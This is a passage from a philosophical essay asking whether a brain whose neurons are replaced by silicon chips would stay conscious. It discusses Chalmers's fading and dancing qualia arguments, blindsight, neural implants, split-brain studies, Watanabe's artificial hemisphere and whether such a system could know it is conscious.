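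Ned Block objects that Chalmers begs the question by calling Joe healthy merely because his signals are normal. Mogensen adds that Chalmers needs to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness is so much harder to accept than Anton syndrome, which really exists. Chalmers could reply that in every known case researchers can point to a missing signal or damaged tissue that explains the mistake. With Joe they could point only to the silicon, so both objections lead to the same disagreement about whether silicon could explain such a mistake.

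I therefore take the patients as a reason to be somewhat less sure that a Joe is impossible. Someone who put the chance that a Joe is possible at 20 per cent might raise it to 30, which would lower their minimum confidence that Robot is conscious from 70 to 60 per cent.

### Blindsight

People with blindsight have the opposite problem. After damage to the primary visual cortex, they say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they do better than chance when they have to guess about objects there. In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described the best-known case, a man called D.B. who could point towards lights he said he couldn't see.

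Blindsight looks like good evidence that signals can guide behaviour without any experience, although a patient who has a very faint experience might report seeing nothing out of caution. The same bias affects experiments on healthy people. When experimenters removed it from tests in which one image masks another, the volunteers no longer showed anything like blindsight. Magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex has produced effects closer to those seen in patients.

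If blindsight patients are right that they lack visual experience in the blind field, their behavior may show what that experience normally does. Block's *Confusion about consciousness* discusses Anthony Marcel's observation that a thirsty blindsight patient wouldn't reach for a glass of water in his blind field. Several writers have concluded that consciousness enables people to use information in reasoning and deliberate action. If they are right, a chip that failed to support experience would probably change the patient's behavior in a way we could detect, as the hopeful observer in the Bayesian example assumed.

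Block warns that the glass of water example involves some poetic licence, because these patients perceive shapes in the blind field too poorly to pick out a glass. The lesion has destroyed much of their visual processing along with the experience, and either loss could explain why they don't reach for it. To separate the two explanations, we would need a patient like Joe, whose processing is intact.

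One man seems to have had both blindsight and a denial of his blindness. In *The “Altitudinal Anton’s Syndrome”* (2013), Carota, Bianchini and colleagues tested a 69-year-old who had lost the upper half of his visual field after a stroke and denied it. He made no deliberate response to anything shown there. But he reacted faster to an image in the lower half when the same image had appeared in the upper half first, so his brain was still processing some of what he couldn't see. Carota and colleagues suggest that blindsight, along with damage to the right hemisphere, may be necessary for someone to deny blindness that affects both sides of their vision.

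That is speculation based on a single patient. But if it were true, unconscious signals would help convince people that they can see, which is very close to what Schwitzgebel fears a silicon chip might do.

### Implants that replace the eye or the ear

In 1995 Chalmers mentioned prosthetic eyes as a prospect for the foreseeable future. Such devices now exist, and devices that replace part of the ear were already in use when he wrote.

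A cochlear implant does the job of the hair cells in the inner ear, which turn vibrations into nerve signals. A processor divides sound into frequency bands, and electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve directly. In *Better speech recognition with cochlear implants*, Blake Wilson and colleagues (1991) tested a new way of coding sound, as short pulses sent to the electrodes one after another. All seven participants, experienced implant users, understood speech much better with it.

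The PRIMA implant is a small chip that replaces light-sensitive cells in the retina of people with advanced macular degeneration. It sits under the retina and stimulates the surviving retinal cells when a camera in a pair of glasses sends it images in near-infrared light. Frank Holz and colleagues (2025) reported the main trial in *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*. Surgeons implanted the chip in 38 people, 32 of whom completed the tests a year later. Of those 32, 26 had a clinically meaningful improvement in reading letters on a chart.

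These people say that they hear voices and see letters, not just that they guess better, and hardly anyone doubts them. So artificial parts can take over a stage of perception, and the person can still consciously hear or see.

The obvious explanation is that the parts these implants replace only supply input. On this view, experience arises in the cortex, which the implants don't replace, whatever the source of its signals. If so, damage to the cortex should remove visual experience even when the eyes work, and stimulating the cortex should produce visual experience even when they don't. We can check both predictions against what doctors have found.

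The first prediction fits cortical blindness, where the pupils still react to light. The second fits results from implants in the visual cortex. In *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex* (2021), Eduardo Fernández and colleagues describe implanting 96 electrodes in a 57-year-old woman who was completely blind. Over six months, stimulation through the electrodes made her see points of light called phosphenes. With several electrodes active at once, she could identify some letters and the boundaries of objects.

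The success of cochlear and retinal implants is almost no evidence for the preservation premise, because someone who thinks that experience requires neurons would have expected these devices to work just as confidently as a functionalist would. The same is true of the cortical implant, despite its location. It bypasses the eye and the optic nerve, but it depends on living cells in the cortex to respond to the current and doesn't replace any of their functions.

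### Devices that do the work of brain cells

Memory prostheses come closer, because they try to reproduce a computation that neurons carry out. In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (2011), Theodore Berger and colleagues describe one they built for rats. They recorded from two connected areas of the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories, while the rats remembered which of two levers they had been shown. They trained a mathematical model to predict the activity of the second area from that of the first. They then disrupted the hippocampus with a drug, which made the rats' memory worse. Performance recovered when electrodes delivered the patterns the model had predicted.

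In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tried a similar system in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Stimulation based on each patient's own brain activity improved short-term memory by 37 per cent. The hippocampus remained in place, so the device helped it rather than replacing it.

Even a complete artificial hippocampus would not show whether consciousness can survive a change of substrate. Surgery in 1953 removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides. He could hardly form new memories of events afterwards, but he could still hold a conversation and do crosswords. If people can stay conscious without the tissue, they would presumably stay conscious with a chip in its place, however the chip worked.

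The closest thing to Chalmers's operation so far used a small circuit of lobster nerve cells that controls the rhythmic movements of part of the stomach. Attila Szücs and colleagues built an electronic neuron that reproduced the firing patterns of these cells and connected it to living ones so that each could influence the other (*Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, 2000). When the living cells' normal rhythm was impaired, adding the electronic neuron restored it.

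This is some evidence that an artificial part can exchange signals with living neurons and keep a circuit working, but it falls well short of showing that an exact replacement is possible. The researchers matched a firing pattern, which leaves out most of the chemistry that made Rosa Cao doubt whether a chip could copy a neuron. Nobody supposes, either, that the circuit had an experience that the electronic neuron might have interrupted.

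### What a more telling experiment would need

The device would have to replace tissue whose loss removes a particular experience. Colour is a good candidate, because damage to a region on the underside of the occipital lobe can leave people seeing only in shades of grey. Suppose engineers could build a chip that took signals from earlier visual areas, processed them as this region does, and sent the results onwards. They could offer it to a woman who had lost her colour vision years ago and was aware of the loss.

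Starting with a known loss has an advantage over the Chip Test. People are bad at noticing that an experience has gone, but several of the patients with Anton syndrome became aware of their condition as their vision came back. The woman would be reporting that her colour experience had returned, and until then she would have had no working colour region that could lead her to believe nothing was wrong.

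The experimenters would have to control for guessing. They could show her colours of equal brightness and make her choose between them, so that she would score at chance with the chip off. To check whether she was being overcautious about faint experiences, they could ask her which of two answers she was more confident about. Because she would want the operation to work, they would need to switch the chip on and off at random, or have it send scrambled signals, without telling her or the person testing her.

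Suppose she could now tell red from green but said that everything still looked grey. This would be an artificial form of blindsight, and evidence that the chip did not support conscious colour vision. The chip might be made of the wrong material, or it might have failed to connect with some area that the original tissue reached.

If she said instead that the colours were back, many people would be impressed, I think rightly. But as with the retinal implant, the colour region might only prepare signals for a later area, made of her own neurons, where the experience arises. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence that the replaced region itself supports the experience. Before fitting the chip, they could try stimulating the later areas directly. If that made her see colours, the missing region wasn't necessary for the experience, and the chip would be just another input device.

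Finding an unnoticed loss would be harder still. If the surgeon replaced a healthy colour region, the team could compare the patient's colour matching and descriptions with careful records from before the operation, which would catch a change like the one the man with the grey spinach missed. But those measurements all depend on signals that the chip sends to the rest of the brain, so the team would still need a way to find out about the experience without relying on those signals.

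## Joining a living brain to an artificial one, or switching between them

Most of the operations described so far put a chip into someone's head and leave it there. A living brain could also be used to test an artificial one. A woman might switch back and forth between a living circuit and an artificial copy while she keeps looking at an apple. Or half of her brain might be joined to an artificial half, and experimenters could ask whether she sees both sides of the room.

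### The Dancing Qualia Argument

Chalmers introduced the switch in 1995 to close a gap in the Fading Qualia Argument, which leaves open whether Robot sees blue where Dave sees red. The new argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that an apple looks red to Dave and blue to his silicon isomorph.
2. Take the systems between them in steps of 10 per cent of the brain. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other, so at least two neighbouring systems have noticeably different experiences.
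3. These neighbours differ in one region, which is neural in one system and silicon in the other.
4. Install a copy of the silicon region as a backup in the head of the neighbour who has neurons there. The backup receives the same inputs as the living circuit, so it stays in the matching state, but it affects nothing until someone flips a switch.
5. When the backup takes over, the first system becomes just like its neighbour in every respect that matters. Its experience changes from red to blue, and changes back when someone flips the switch again.
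6. The subject notices nothing, because its functional organisation is exactly what it would have been without the flip.
7. A rational person who was paying attention could not miss such a change. So the supposition in line 1 is false.

The same reasoning applies if silicon produces no experience at all, except that the colours would flicker between vivid and pale. In 1995 Chalmers thought this argument even more convincing than the fading one, because the change is sudden and happens while the subject is watching. He later thought the fading argument was stronger.

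He admits some exceptions. A very mild inversion could escape notice, such as one between two dark reds separated by nine indistinguishable steps. A chip that ran much faster than neurons could not share a brain with them, so the argument does not rule out an inversion caused by speed alone. The switched region must also be fairly small. If it were half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person with no earlier experience to compare with the present one.

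Chalmers adds that anyone who rejects line 7 should worry that their own colour experiences are changing without their noticing. The molecules in a living brain change all the time while its organisation stays the same, and if experience depended on such details, it might be changing too. An opponent can answer that this turnover replaces molecules with others of the same kind, whereas the switch replaces neurons with silicon. But the opponent would still have to say which differences in kind matter, and why.

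Chalmers says there is no point in performing the experiment, since we know that he would report a constant red. He also says that he would come out of it more convinced than before that experience depends on organisation. These claims conflict, because a report he would be certain to make whichever theory is true shouldn't convince even him.

### A change of experience and an experience of change

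The best-known criticism is van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima's *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (1998). They accept line 7 but deny that the situation it describes ever arises. In their example, a switch connects Bob to either his own visual cortex or a silicon duplicate. They call the whole system CarboBob when the living cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is.

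CarboBob sees a red apple, and after the flip, SiliBob sees a blue one. The two systems therefore have different experiences, but it doesn't follow that either system experiences a difference. To experience one, SiliBob would need to be able to compare the earlier red with the present blue. Chalmers infers an experience of change from a change of experience when he writes that "my experience" will change "before my eyes", as if one viewer were watching both. Van Heuveln and colleagues call this an equivocation. They don't insist that the story contains two people, because they think any way of counting people would beg the question.

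They then argue that the gap can't be filled. SiliBob could notice a change only by remembering how the apple looked before. On their view, remembering a colour means reactivating some of the mechanisms involved in seeing it, and those mechanisms are now made of silicon. So SiliBob remembers a blue apple, and to him it has always been blue. They also imagine a switch that replaces the whole brain and destroys the old one. The new brain would be the same even if the old one had never existed, so it is hard to see how it could notice that its predecessor had seen red.

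Van Heuveln and colleagues seem right about the equivocation, but the second part of their case depends on where remembered colours come from. If some of the tissue that supports colour memory lies outside the switched region, SiliBob might see blue, remember red and still say that nothing had changed. He would then be as badly out of touch with his experience as Chalmers claimed. Van Heuveln and colleagues cite psychological evidence that memory reuses the mechanisms of perception, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

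Even on their account, SiliBob wrongly believes that the apple looks the way it did a second ago. This mistake is easier to accept than Joe's because it concerns a past experience, and people often misremember those. Michel and colleagues gave a similar explanation for some patients with brain damage, who may fail to notice their blindness because the lesion has destroyed the tissue they would need to imagine normal sight.

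### What the subject remembers after switching back

A defender of switching might instead ask for the woman's report after switching back. The chips would run her colour vision for a minute, her neurons would take over again, and she would then describe what the minute was like. She would be using a fully biological brain when she gave her report, so people who distrust silicon would have no special reason to distrust her introspection. This seems to avoid the audience problem, which arose because the patient still depended on the chip when she gave her report.

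But she has to rely on her memory of that minute, and the chip helped to form it. An exact chip sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the neurons would have sent, so it leaves the same changes in her synapses. The idle neurons kept receiving their usual inputs, so when she switches back, her whole brain is as it would have been if nobody had touched the switch. She will remember seeing a red apple whether or not she saw anything, so her memory adds no evidence about whether an exact chip preserves experience.

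People who wake from a general anaesthetic usually find a gap in their memory, so we might expect her to find one too. But an anaesthetic also stops the brain from forming memories. Patients sedated with midazolam may talk to their doctors during a procedure and remember none of it later, so a gap in her memory wouldn't show that she had no experience. An unbroken memory wouldn't show that she did, either, if something without experience could have formed it.

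Switching is more useful when the copy is inexact. The comparison takes seconds, so the woman's expectations have no time to adapt, as they may in people who slowly lose their sight to glaucoma. Experimenters could flip the switch on a random half of 100 trials and ask her each time whether the colour had changed. Someone guessing would get 60 or more right less than 3 per cent of the time. A score of 90 would show that the chip was doing something different from the tissue, while a score of 50 would suggest only that the chip was a good copy.

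A high score would also need careful interpretation. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, points out that if the brain is indeterministic, a living circuit and its copy may drift into different states even though both work properly. He compares this to two videos generated by the same random program. Each looks normal, but a viewer might notice something wrong if someone alternated their frames. Chalmers could answer by having the engineers copy one circuit's state into the other at each flip. In a real experiment, it would be simpler to include trials that switch between two identical chips. If the woman noticed those flips as well, she would be detecting the switch itself rather than the change from living tissue to silicon.

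### Split brains and Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, of the University of Tokyo, wants to join a living brain hemisphere to an artificial one. His idea comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading.

Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field. *phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes a typical experiment, in which the patient looks at a fixed point and an image appears on one side for 100 milliseconds, too briefly for her to move her eyes towards it. Screens hide her hands. In the classic results, a patient could name an object shown on the right, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech. When an object was shown on the left, she would say that she had seen nothing, yet her left hand could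 pick out the matching object by touch. Roger Sperry, who won a Nobel Prize for this work, concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness.

Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, proposed replacing one hemisphere of a subject's brain with a device and testing whether the subject has visual experience on the device's side. In the abstract of a later lecture, OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), the question is whether the right and left visual fields appear as "a unified whole". If they do, Watanabe concludes that consciousness resides in the device and has joined with the consciousness in the living hemisphere.

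Under his proposal, according to Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, a surgeon would cut the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles, the anterior and posterior commissures, and insert a flat chip with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would encourage the cut fibres to grow onto the chip, which would read from and write to all the fibres needed to connect the two hemispheres. The artificial hemisphere would be a simulated network of spiking neurons. Its wiring would come from scans of a dead person's brain, and training, for instance on a lifetime's worth of video, would tune its connection strengths.

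All this is a proposal. Watanabe told Tada (2022) that he would begin with laboratory animals, intended eventually to try it on himself, and hoped the interface would be achievable within 20 years. In *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), he still presented the test as future work.

The design has an advantage over an artificial colour region, which might only feed signals to a later area in the same hemisphere. In Watanabe's design, the living hemisphere has no early visual areas for the device's half of the visual field. He therefore assumes a "master-master" arrangement, in which each hemisphere produces the experience of its own half rather than just supplying the other with data.

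The split-brain findings give this assumption less support than he suggests. *Split brain* (2017), by Yair Pinto and colleagues, reports tests of two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Neither could compare images across the two halves of the visual field, as Sperry would have expected. But both could report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in the field. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness. Two patients are a small sample, and their hemispheres may have exchanged some information through deeper parts of the brain. Still, a subject's ability to talk about both halves of the room doesn't show that two streams of consciousness have merged.

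Even if Sperry was right about separated hemispheres, connected ones may work differently. In the 1970s, Charles Gross and his colleagues recorded from cells in monkeys' temporal lobes that responded to objects on both sides of the visual field. After surgeons cut the fibres between the hemispheres, the cells no longer responded to objects on the side that the other hemisphere handled. So a normal hemisphere also represents that side, using signals from the other hemisphere. This activity might contribute to the experience of that side, in which case an unconscious device could produce the experience by sending suitable signals to the living hemisphere.

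### Could the signals alone produce the report?

Watanabe replies that the signals crossing the interface don't carry enough detail. He thinks the subject could tell apart two objects on the device's side by sight, even though nothing passing through the interface distinguished them. He admits that this is "clearly violating the law of physics", but thinks it probably happens in ordinary brains already.

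If he were right about the signals, a red apple and a green one shown on the device's side would lead to exactly the same signals across the interface. The living hemisphere, which controls the subject's speech, would then be in the same condition in both cases. The subject would say "red" equally often for each apple, and would be right half the time if the experimenters showed the two apples equally often. Any better score would mean that the signals differed.

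Information theory states this generally. Let X be the object shown to the device, S everything that crosses to the living side, and Y the subject's report. If X can affect Y only through S, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; S)

where I(X; Y) is the amount of information, in bits, that the report gives about the object. Naming one of two equally likely apples without error takes one bit, so at least one bit must have crossed.

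Watanabe suggests that chaotic fluctuations in neural activity cross between the hemispheres. A small change spreads through the whole system, as in the butterfly effect, but nobody could trace the fluctuations back to their source without knowing the starting state of every neuron with infinite precision. He concludes that the hemispheres don't exchange information in the ordinary sense. But the inequality applies whether or not a scientist could decode the signals. If the living hemisphere reliably gives the right answer, then the fluctuations carried the information and the hemisphere used it.

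He also has a weaker point, that the fibres might be unable to carry the whole detailed picture. In that case, if the subject experiences the detail, it must be somewhere outside the living hemisphere. But she can only tell experimenters about a little of it at a time. When they ask about the bottom left corner, the living hemisphere can send a query across the fibres and get an answer back, much as the introspection module did in Schwitzgebel's thirst example. A series of small answers could support a confident report of a complete and detailed scene, and might even lead her to believe that she had been seeing all of it at once.

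Suppose engineers record every signal the artificial hemisphere sends during a brief flash. Later they return the living hemisphere to its state before the flash, switch off the artificial one, and play the recording through the interface. The living hemisphere receives the same signals as before and gives the same report of a whole visual field. Hardly anyone thinks a recording of nerve signals sees the apple. So the report doesn't depend on a working artificial hemisphere, let alone a conscious one.

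Under known physics, Watanabe's test is still open to the objection that the living part would say the same thing whenever it received the right signals. The objection would fail if he were right about the physics. His interface is meant to record everything that crosses it, so researchers could look for trials in which the crossing signals were the same but the subject still named the correct apple. Such trials would be extraordinary evidence for his view, though experimenters would first suspect that information had crossed by a path they failed to record.

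Assuming that the subject's introspection is perfect doesn't help either. She might know for certain that she was seeing the left side of the room and still not know which hemisphere was producing the experience, so "seeing for ourselves" can't tell us which one it was without the master-master assumption.

Watanabe also describes a version for animals that needs no artificial hemisphere. Researchers would connect two living hemispheres through an artificial link and test whether the animal could match images on its left and right. They would then filter out the fluctuations. If the animal failed only when the filter was on, he would count this as strong support for his theory. The result would show that the task needed the fluctuations, but this might be because they carried information about the images. A theory that identifies consciousness with something else could accept that.

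### Linking two living brains

In 1997 the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein imagined a colour-blind scientist who knows everything about colour vision except what colours look like. Other people's descriptions don't help her, but a cable of neurons might, if it ran from the colour areas of a normal brain to the corresponding areas of hers. They thought that experience is private partly because it has to be translated into words, a step that such a cable could avoid.

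The biologist Michael Levin describes a range of connections in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022). At one end, a scientist measures someone else's brain from outside. Further along, electrodes record one person's neural activity and feed it to another person through a sensory-substitution device. At the far end, the two brains fuse, as the parts of a single brain already have. Levin argues that a scientist can study another system's behaviour and remain the same self, but must change to gain first-hand knowledge of its consciousness.

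With a cable or a sensory device, the receiver's own brain could produce whatever she feels. If she sees red for the first time, she learns that her brain can produce the experience of red when it gets the right input, which is close to what the cortical implants have shown with points of light. Fusion might leave only one subject, which would know its own experience directly but couldn't tell whether both parts had been conscious before they joined. A silicon half that felt nothing on its own might have become part of a conscious system only through the connection, or it might still be contributing only signals.

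The closest thing to data on a bridge between brains comes from Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 and joined at the head. A band of tissue connects their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. In 2011 the journalist Susan Dominus reported in *The New York Times Magazine* that one girl seemed to react to what the other tasted, and that their family believed each could see through her sister's eyes. When doctors covered one twin's eyes and flashed a light in front of her sister, they recorded a response at the back of the covered twin's head.

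Much of this evidence consists of what relatives and a reporter saw, and there has been little controlled research. The observations suggest that sensory signals can pass from one person's head to another's and affect what the second person reports. It is less clear that the twins share a single sensation. A sweet taste on Tatiana's tongue could lead to two experiences, one in each brain, just as one loud noise can startle two people. Experimenters could learn more by testing how finely each girl can distinguish what her sister sees, but even perfect scores would be compatible with two separate experiences. And because both brains are made of neurons, the case can't show whether a silicon brain connected to a living one would feel anything.

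In *Wada Test + Phenomenal Puzzles*, Frerichs proposes testing the brain's hemispheres one at a time. In the Wada test, doctors briefly anaesthetise one side of the brain to find out what the other can do. Frerichs would combine it with puzzles that are supposed to require experience to solve. Solving them might suggest that a living hemisphere is conscious. But an exact silicon copy would solve every puzzle the original could, with or without experience, so its success wouldn't show that it was conscious.

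### Coupling a brain to a quantum processor

In 2024 Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing work, Christof Koch and several colleagues proposed a connection through quantum entanglement. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states that would exclude one another in everyday life. They conjecture that conscious experience arises whenever a superposition forms. Two systems can also become entangled, so that neither has a complete quantum state of its own, and on this view entanglement could join the two into a single experience.

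One proposal is to couple a human brain to a quantum processor so that the two become entangled. If quantum superposition gives rise to conscious experience, the person's experience should become richer as the shared superposition grows, and she might be able to report the change. Nobody has built such an interface, and it is doubtful whether a warm, wet brain can keep superpositions intact long enough to matter.

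Some of the groundwork is more feasible. In 2018 researchers in China reported that forms of xenon whose nuclei have spin, a quantum property, were weaker anaesthetics in mice than forms without it. Neven and his colleagues want to look for similar effects in flies and brain organoids. A reliable difference would suggest that quantum properties affect how brains work. It wouldn't show that a superposition feels like anything, since an anaesthetic also changes the signals neurons send.

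The difficulty with the human experiment is that entanglement by itself can't change what anyone says. Take one two-state system in the brain and one in the processor, and entangle them in the state

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Here, both systems will be found in state 0 or both in state 1, with equal chances. A coin toss could also set both systems to 0 or both to 1 without entangling them. The two arrangements are physically different, and an experimenter who measured both halves together could tell them apart. But the outcomes of any measurement on the brain's half alone have the same probabilities in both. A spoken report is a physical process on the brain's side, so if nothing more passes between brain and processor, the woman is equally likely to say that her experience has become richer whether or not the two are entangled.

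In practice, connecting the processor would probably disturb her brain, and she might well notice. Experimenters would need a control that caused the same disturbance without the entanglement. According to standard quantum mechanics, she would then give the same reports in both conditions, even if her experience had expanded enormously in one of them.

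## Whether the changed system could know that it is conscious

Outside observers may never settle whether the woman with the silicon brain is conscious, but she might be better placed to know. Suppose she is drinking coffee. She remembers how coffee used to taste, judges that she is tasting it now, and concludes that she is still conscious. Babic and Wilson would say that her judgement, if it comes from introspection, outweighs any outside finding that she is not conscious. But she might have made the same judgement without tasting anything.

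### The same judgement without the experience

Philosophers know this difficulty as the paradox of phenomenal judgement. Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, sets it out as an objection to epiphenomenalism, the view that brain states cause experiences but experiences cause nothing physical in return. On this view, a mosquito bite makes you feel an itch, but your brain state alone moves your hand to scratch. The objection runs roughly like this:

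1. If epiphenomenalism is true, you could have a zombie twin, whose brain does exactly what yours does but who feels nothing.
2. When a mosquito bites her, she scratches and says "Itchiness feels like this", just as you do.
3. So she has the same belief as you, formed by the same mechanism.
4. Her belief is false and unjustified.
5. If the same mechanism formed your belief, yours is unjustified too.
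6. But your belief clearly is justified, so epiphenomenalism is false.

Most people can treat the zombie twin as a philosophical device, since she exists in another possible world, but the woman with the chips can't, because she is herself the unconscious system if the preservation premise is false.

Her problem also arises for people who reject epiphenomenalism. Someone who thinks an itch is a process in neurons can say that the original's itches caused her to judge that she itched. But exact chips have the same effects as the neurons they replaced, so they would cause the same judgement whether or not any process in them was an itch.

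### Chalmers on acquaintance

Chalmers answers that a conscious person's experience is itself evidence, which her unconscious counterpart lacks. He calls her relation to the experience acquaintance. The taste of coffee, for example, is directly present to her, so she doesn't infer it from its effects on her. In 1996 he used this to reject line 5, arguing that a belief's justification doesn't depend only on the brain mechanism that produced it.

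He later rejected line 3 as well. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. Mary can already think of the experience of red as "whatever ripe tomatoes cause in other people". When she sees a ripe tomato, she can also think of the experience in terms of what it is like. Chalmers holds that this new thought is partly made of the experience. Yetter-Chappell compares this to running a tune through your head to think about a song whose name you have forgotten.

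If Chalmers is right, when a changed system that is conscious says "coffee tastes like this", the taste is part of its thought, so the thought can hardly be wrong about the taste. If the system isn't conscious, its chips still produce the same sentence, but it has no such thought.

Acquaintance matters more to the woman than it did before the operation. Reliabilists hold that a belief counts as knowledge if it came from a process that generally produces true beliefs. On that account, if the chips preserve experience, her introspection still works and she knows that she is conscious. But she has a reason for doubt that ordinary people don't have, because she has learned that introspection would lead her to believe she is conscious whether or not the chips preserve experience. Similarly, someone who hears that half the thermometers in a shop are stuck at 20 degrees can't rely on the one she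 bought there when it reads 20, even if it works. If the woman is acquainted with her experience, she has a basis for her belief besides what introspection leads her to believe.

Chalmers claimed that only acquaintance with an experience could make a judgement about it certain. Bayne, in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, argues that Chalmers can't sustain this claim. If a subject can't be certain that her introspection is reliable, it is hard to see how she can be certain that she is acquainted with an experience and not merely disposed to say that she is.

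Robert Kirk has a different objection. Suppose your brain processes also produce tiny electric currents that match them in structure and affect nothing. You would know nothing about these currents. Kirk asks how you could know about your experiences if they had no effects either. Yetter-Chappell answers that your experiences, unlike the currents, are part of you. This explains why you could know about only the experiences if a subject is at least partly made of experiences, as she thinks a dualist should say. It won't persuade someone who thinks a subject is a physical system, and even if it is right, the chips still produce every word the woman says about her experience.

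### Dretske's question

People who have never had an operation may also struggle to say how they know that they are conscious. In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* (2003), Dretske assumes that his readers know they are conscious and asks how they know it. If you look at a newspaper and then close your eyes, the newspaper stays the same, so you couldn't have learned from anything you saw in it that you were seeing it. Likewise, you can feel the difference between glass and sandpaper, but not the difference between feeling glass and not feeling it.

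Dretske argues that even if a pain, unlike a newspaper, exists only when someone feels it, that doesn't explain how you know you are in pain. He invents the word "crock" for a rock that you are looking at. There would be no crocks if you were a zombie, but a crock looks exactly like a rock, so looking at one doesn't tell you that it is a crock. He thinks pain may be like this. Without your awareness of it, a toothache would be only what he calls protopain, perhaps just the damage in the tooth, which a zombie could have too. He asks how you know that you are feeling pain and not merely in a state of protopain.

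Dretske accepts that we know we are conscious by introspection, but he says this only names the way we know. He can explain how he learned that there is beer in the fridge by describing the bottle he saw, but he can't find an experience inside himself that he recognises by its features in the same way. He also objects that Chalmers never explains how having an experience makes someone aware that she is having it. In Dretske's view, infants and animals are conscious but don't know that they are, so having experiences can't be enough to know that one has them.

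A defender of acquaintance can reply that infants lack the concepts to form the judgement, and that the woman has had them for years. The defender can also argue that if nobody felt a toothache, nothing would have the features we notice in one, because what we notice is the hurting. These replies seem reasonable, but neither provides the mechanism that Dretske wanted.

Dretske's puzzle applies to the original as much as to the changed system. If the original somehow knew that she was conscious, a conscious changed system presumably knows in the same way. But the original didn't need to solve the puzzle, because hardly anyone doubted that she was conscious. After the operation, biological theorists of consciousness doubt that the changed system is conscious, and it can't point to anything that shows they are wrong.

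Some colleagues suggested to Dretske that zombies have no beliefs, in which case anyone who believes that she isn't a zombie must be right. He replied that this argument fails if zombies have beliefs but no feelings, and that a belief can be guaranteed to be true without being knowledge. For example, someone who merely guesses that her body contains potassium must be right, because she would be dead without it, but she doesn't know that it does.

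In *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game*, Floridi offers another answer to Dretske, a game with versions that conscious humans can win but zombies and robots can't. The game can't help the woman, because an exact isomorph would make every move the original would have made.

### The reply that nothing is missing

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for evidence that an unconscious isomorph would lack. Analytical functionalists think the meaning of "pain" rules out an isomorph without pain, so on their view the changed system knows about its pains just as the original did.

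Illusionists reach a similar result by denying that experience, as Chalmers understands it, exists. They say that we judge that we have it, and that only this judgement needs explaining. *Twilight of the Zombies* illustrates the idea with a narrator who learns from a scanner that he has no qualia, although his family and friends do. The technicians can't find a fault in the machine, but he still tells readers that they can't imagine what it "felt like" to find this out.

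If illusionism is true, the operation can't take away the woman's phenomenal consciousness, because she never had any. But this reply requires rejecting the continuity argument's first line, which most people are surer of than any theory. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* rejects the illusionist reply but concedes that it is unclear how an experience could justify a judgement it played no part in producing, even if the judgement is true. The paper's answer is that acquaintance with the experience justifies the judgement.

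Most materialists, according to Chalmers, instead can conceive of zombies but deny that there could be any, because they think experience is physical. That doesn't settle whether the woman is conscious, because a zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person and she isn't a physical duplicate of anyone. A materialist such as Ned Block can therefore say that every physical duplicate of the original would be conscious and still wonder whether something is missing in her.

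### What her memories can tell her

A person whose substrate has changed might try to use her memories to settle whether she is still conscious. She remembers forty years of experiences, such as breakfasts and headaches, and everything seems to have continued as before.

But she would have these memories whether or not she is conscious now. The original's brain stored them in its physical structure, and the chips have copied whatever in that structure affects what she thinks and says. A photograph of a lit lamp is good evidence that the lamp was once on, and so is a perfect copy of the photograph, but neither can show whether the lamp is on now. Her memories are evidence that the original was conscious, which nobody doubted, but they are not evidence for or against the preservation premise.

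Her sense that coffee tastes the same is no better evidence that she is conscious. Even if she were unconscious, the chips would compare the present signal with a stored one, detect a match, and produce the words "just as I remember it".

An old sceptical hypothesis says that the world came into existence five minutes ago, complete with its apparent past. *Are Zombies Logically Possible?* calls this coherent but "spectacularly unlikely". Yet something close to it is true of an upload that remembers forty years of life but has existed in its present form for only five minutes. Its memories are still trustworthy, because engineers copied them from a brain that lived through the events. But they are evidence about the life of that brain, and they would seem just as real if the engineers had made them up.

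Acquaintance is also limited to the experience she is having now. Her memory of yesterday's coffee is a record that the chips would have made even if she hadn't been conscious. She can reason that she was very probably conscious yesterday, because she is conscious now and her chips haven't changed overnight. But she can't tell by acquaintance whether she has lost some part of her experience, any more than the man with the grey spinach could.

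### Knowledge that she can't pass on

If acquaintance does give knowledge, and the woman is conscious, she knows first-hand of a case of consciousness without neurons. Babic and Wilson say nobody has such a case.

Normally, if she knows that the milk has gone off, she can tell her husband, and then he knows too. But telling him that she is conscious doesn't give him that knowledge, because he would hear the same words if she weren't. So he may reasonably doubt something she is reasonably sure of, and they can't resolve the disagreement by pooling their evidence, because she can't give him hers.

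She could also apply Hyslop's version of Mill's argument, which starts from the brain, to other patients whose brains consist of chips of the same design. Each patient could be justified in believing that the others are conscious, even though outsiders would not be. An outsider could gain this justification by having the operation, provided that it preserved consciousness. If it didn't, the patients would still assure one another that they were conscious, but this would be false, so none of them would know it.

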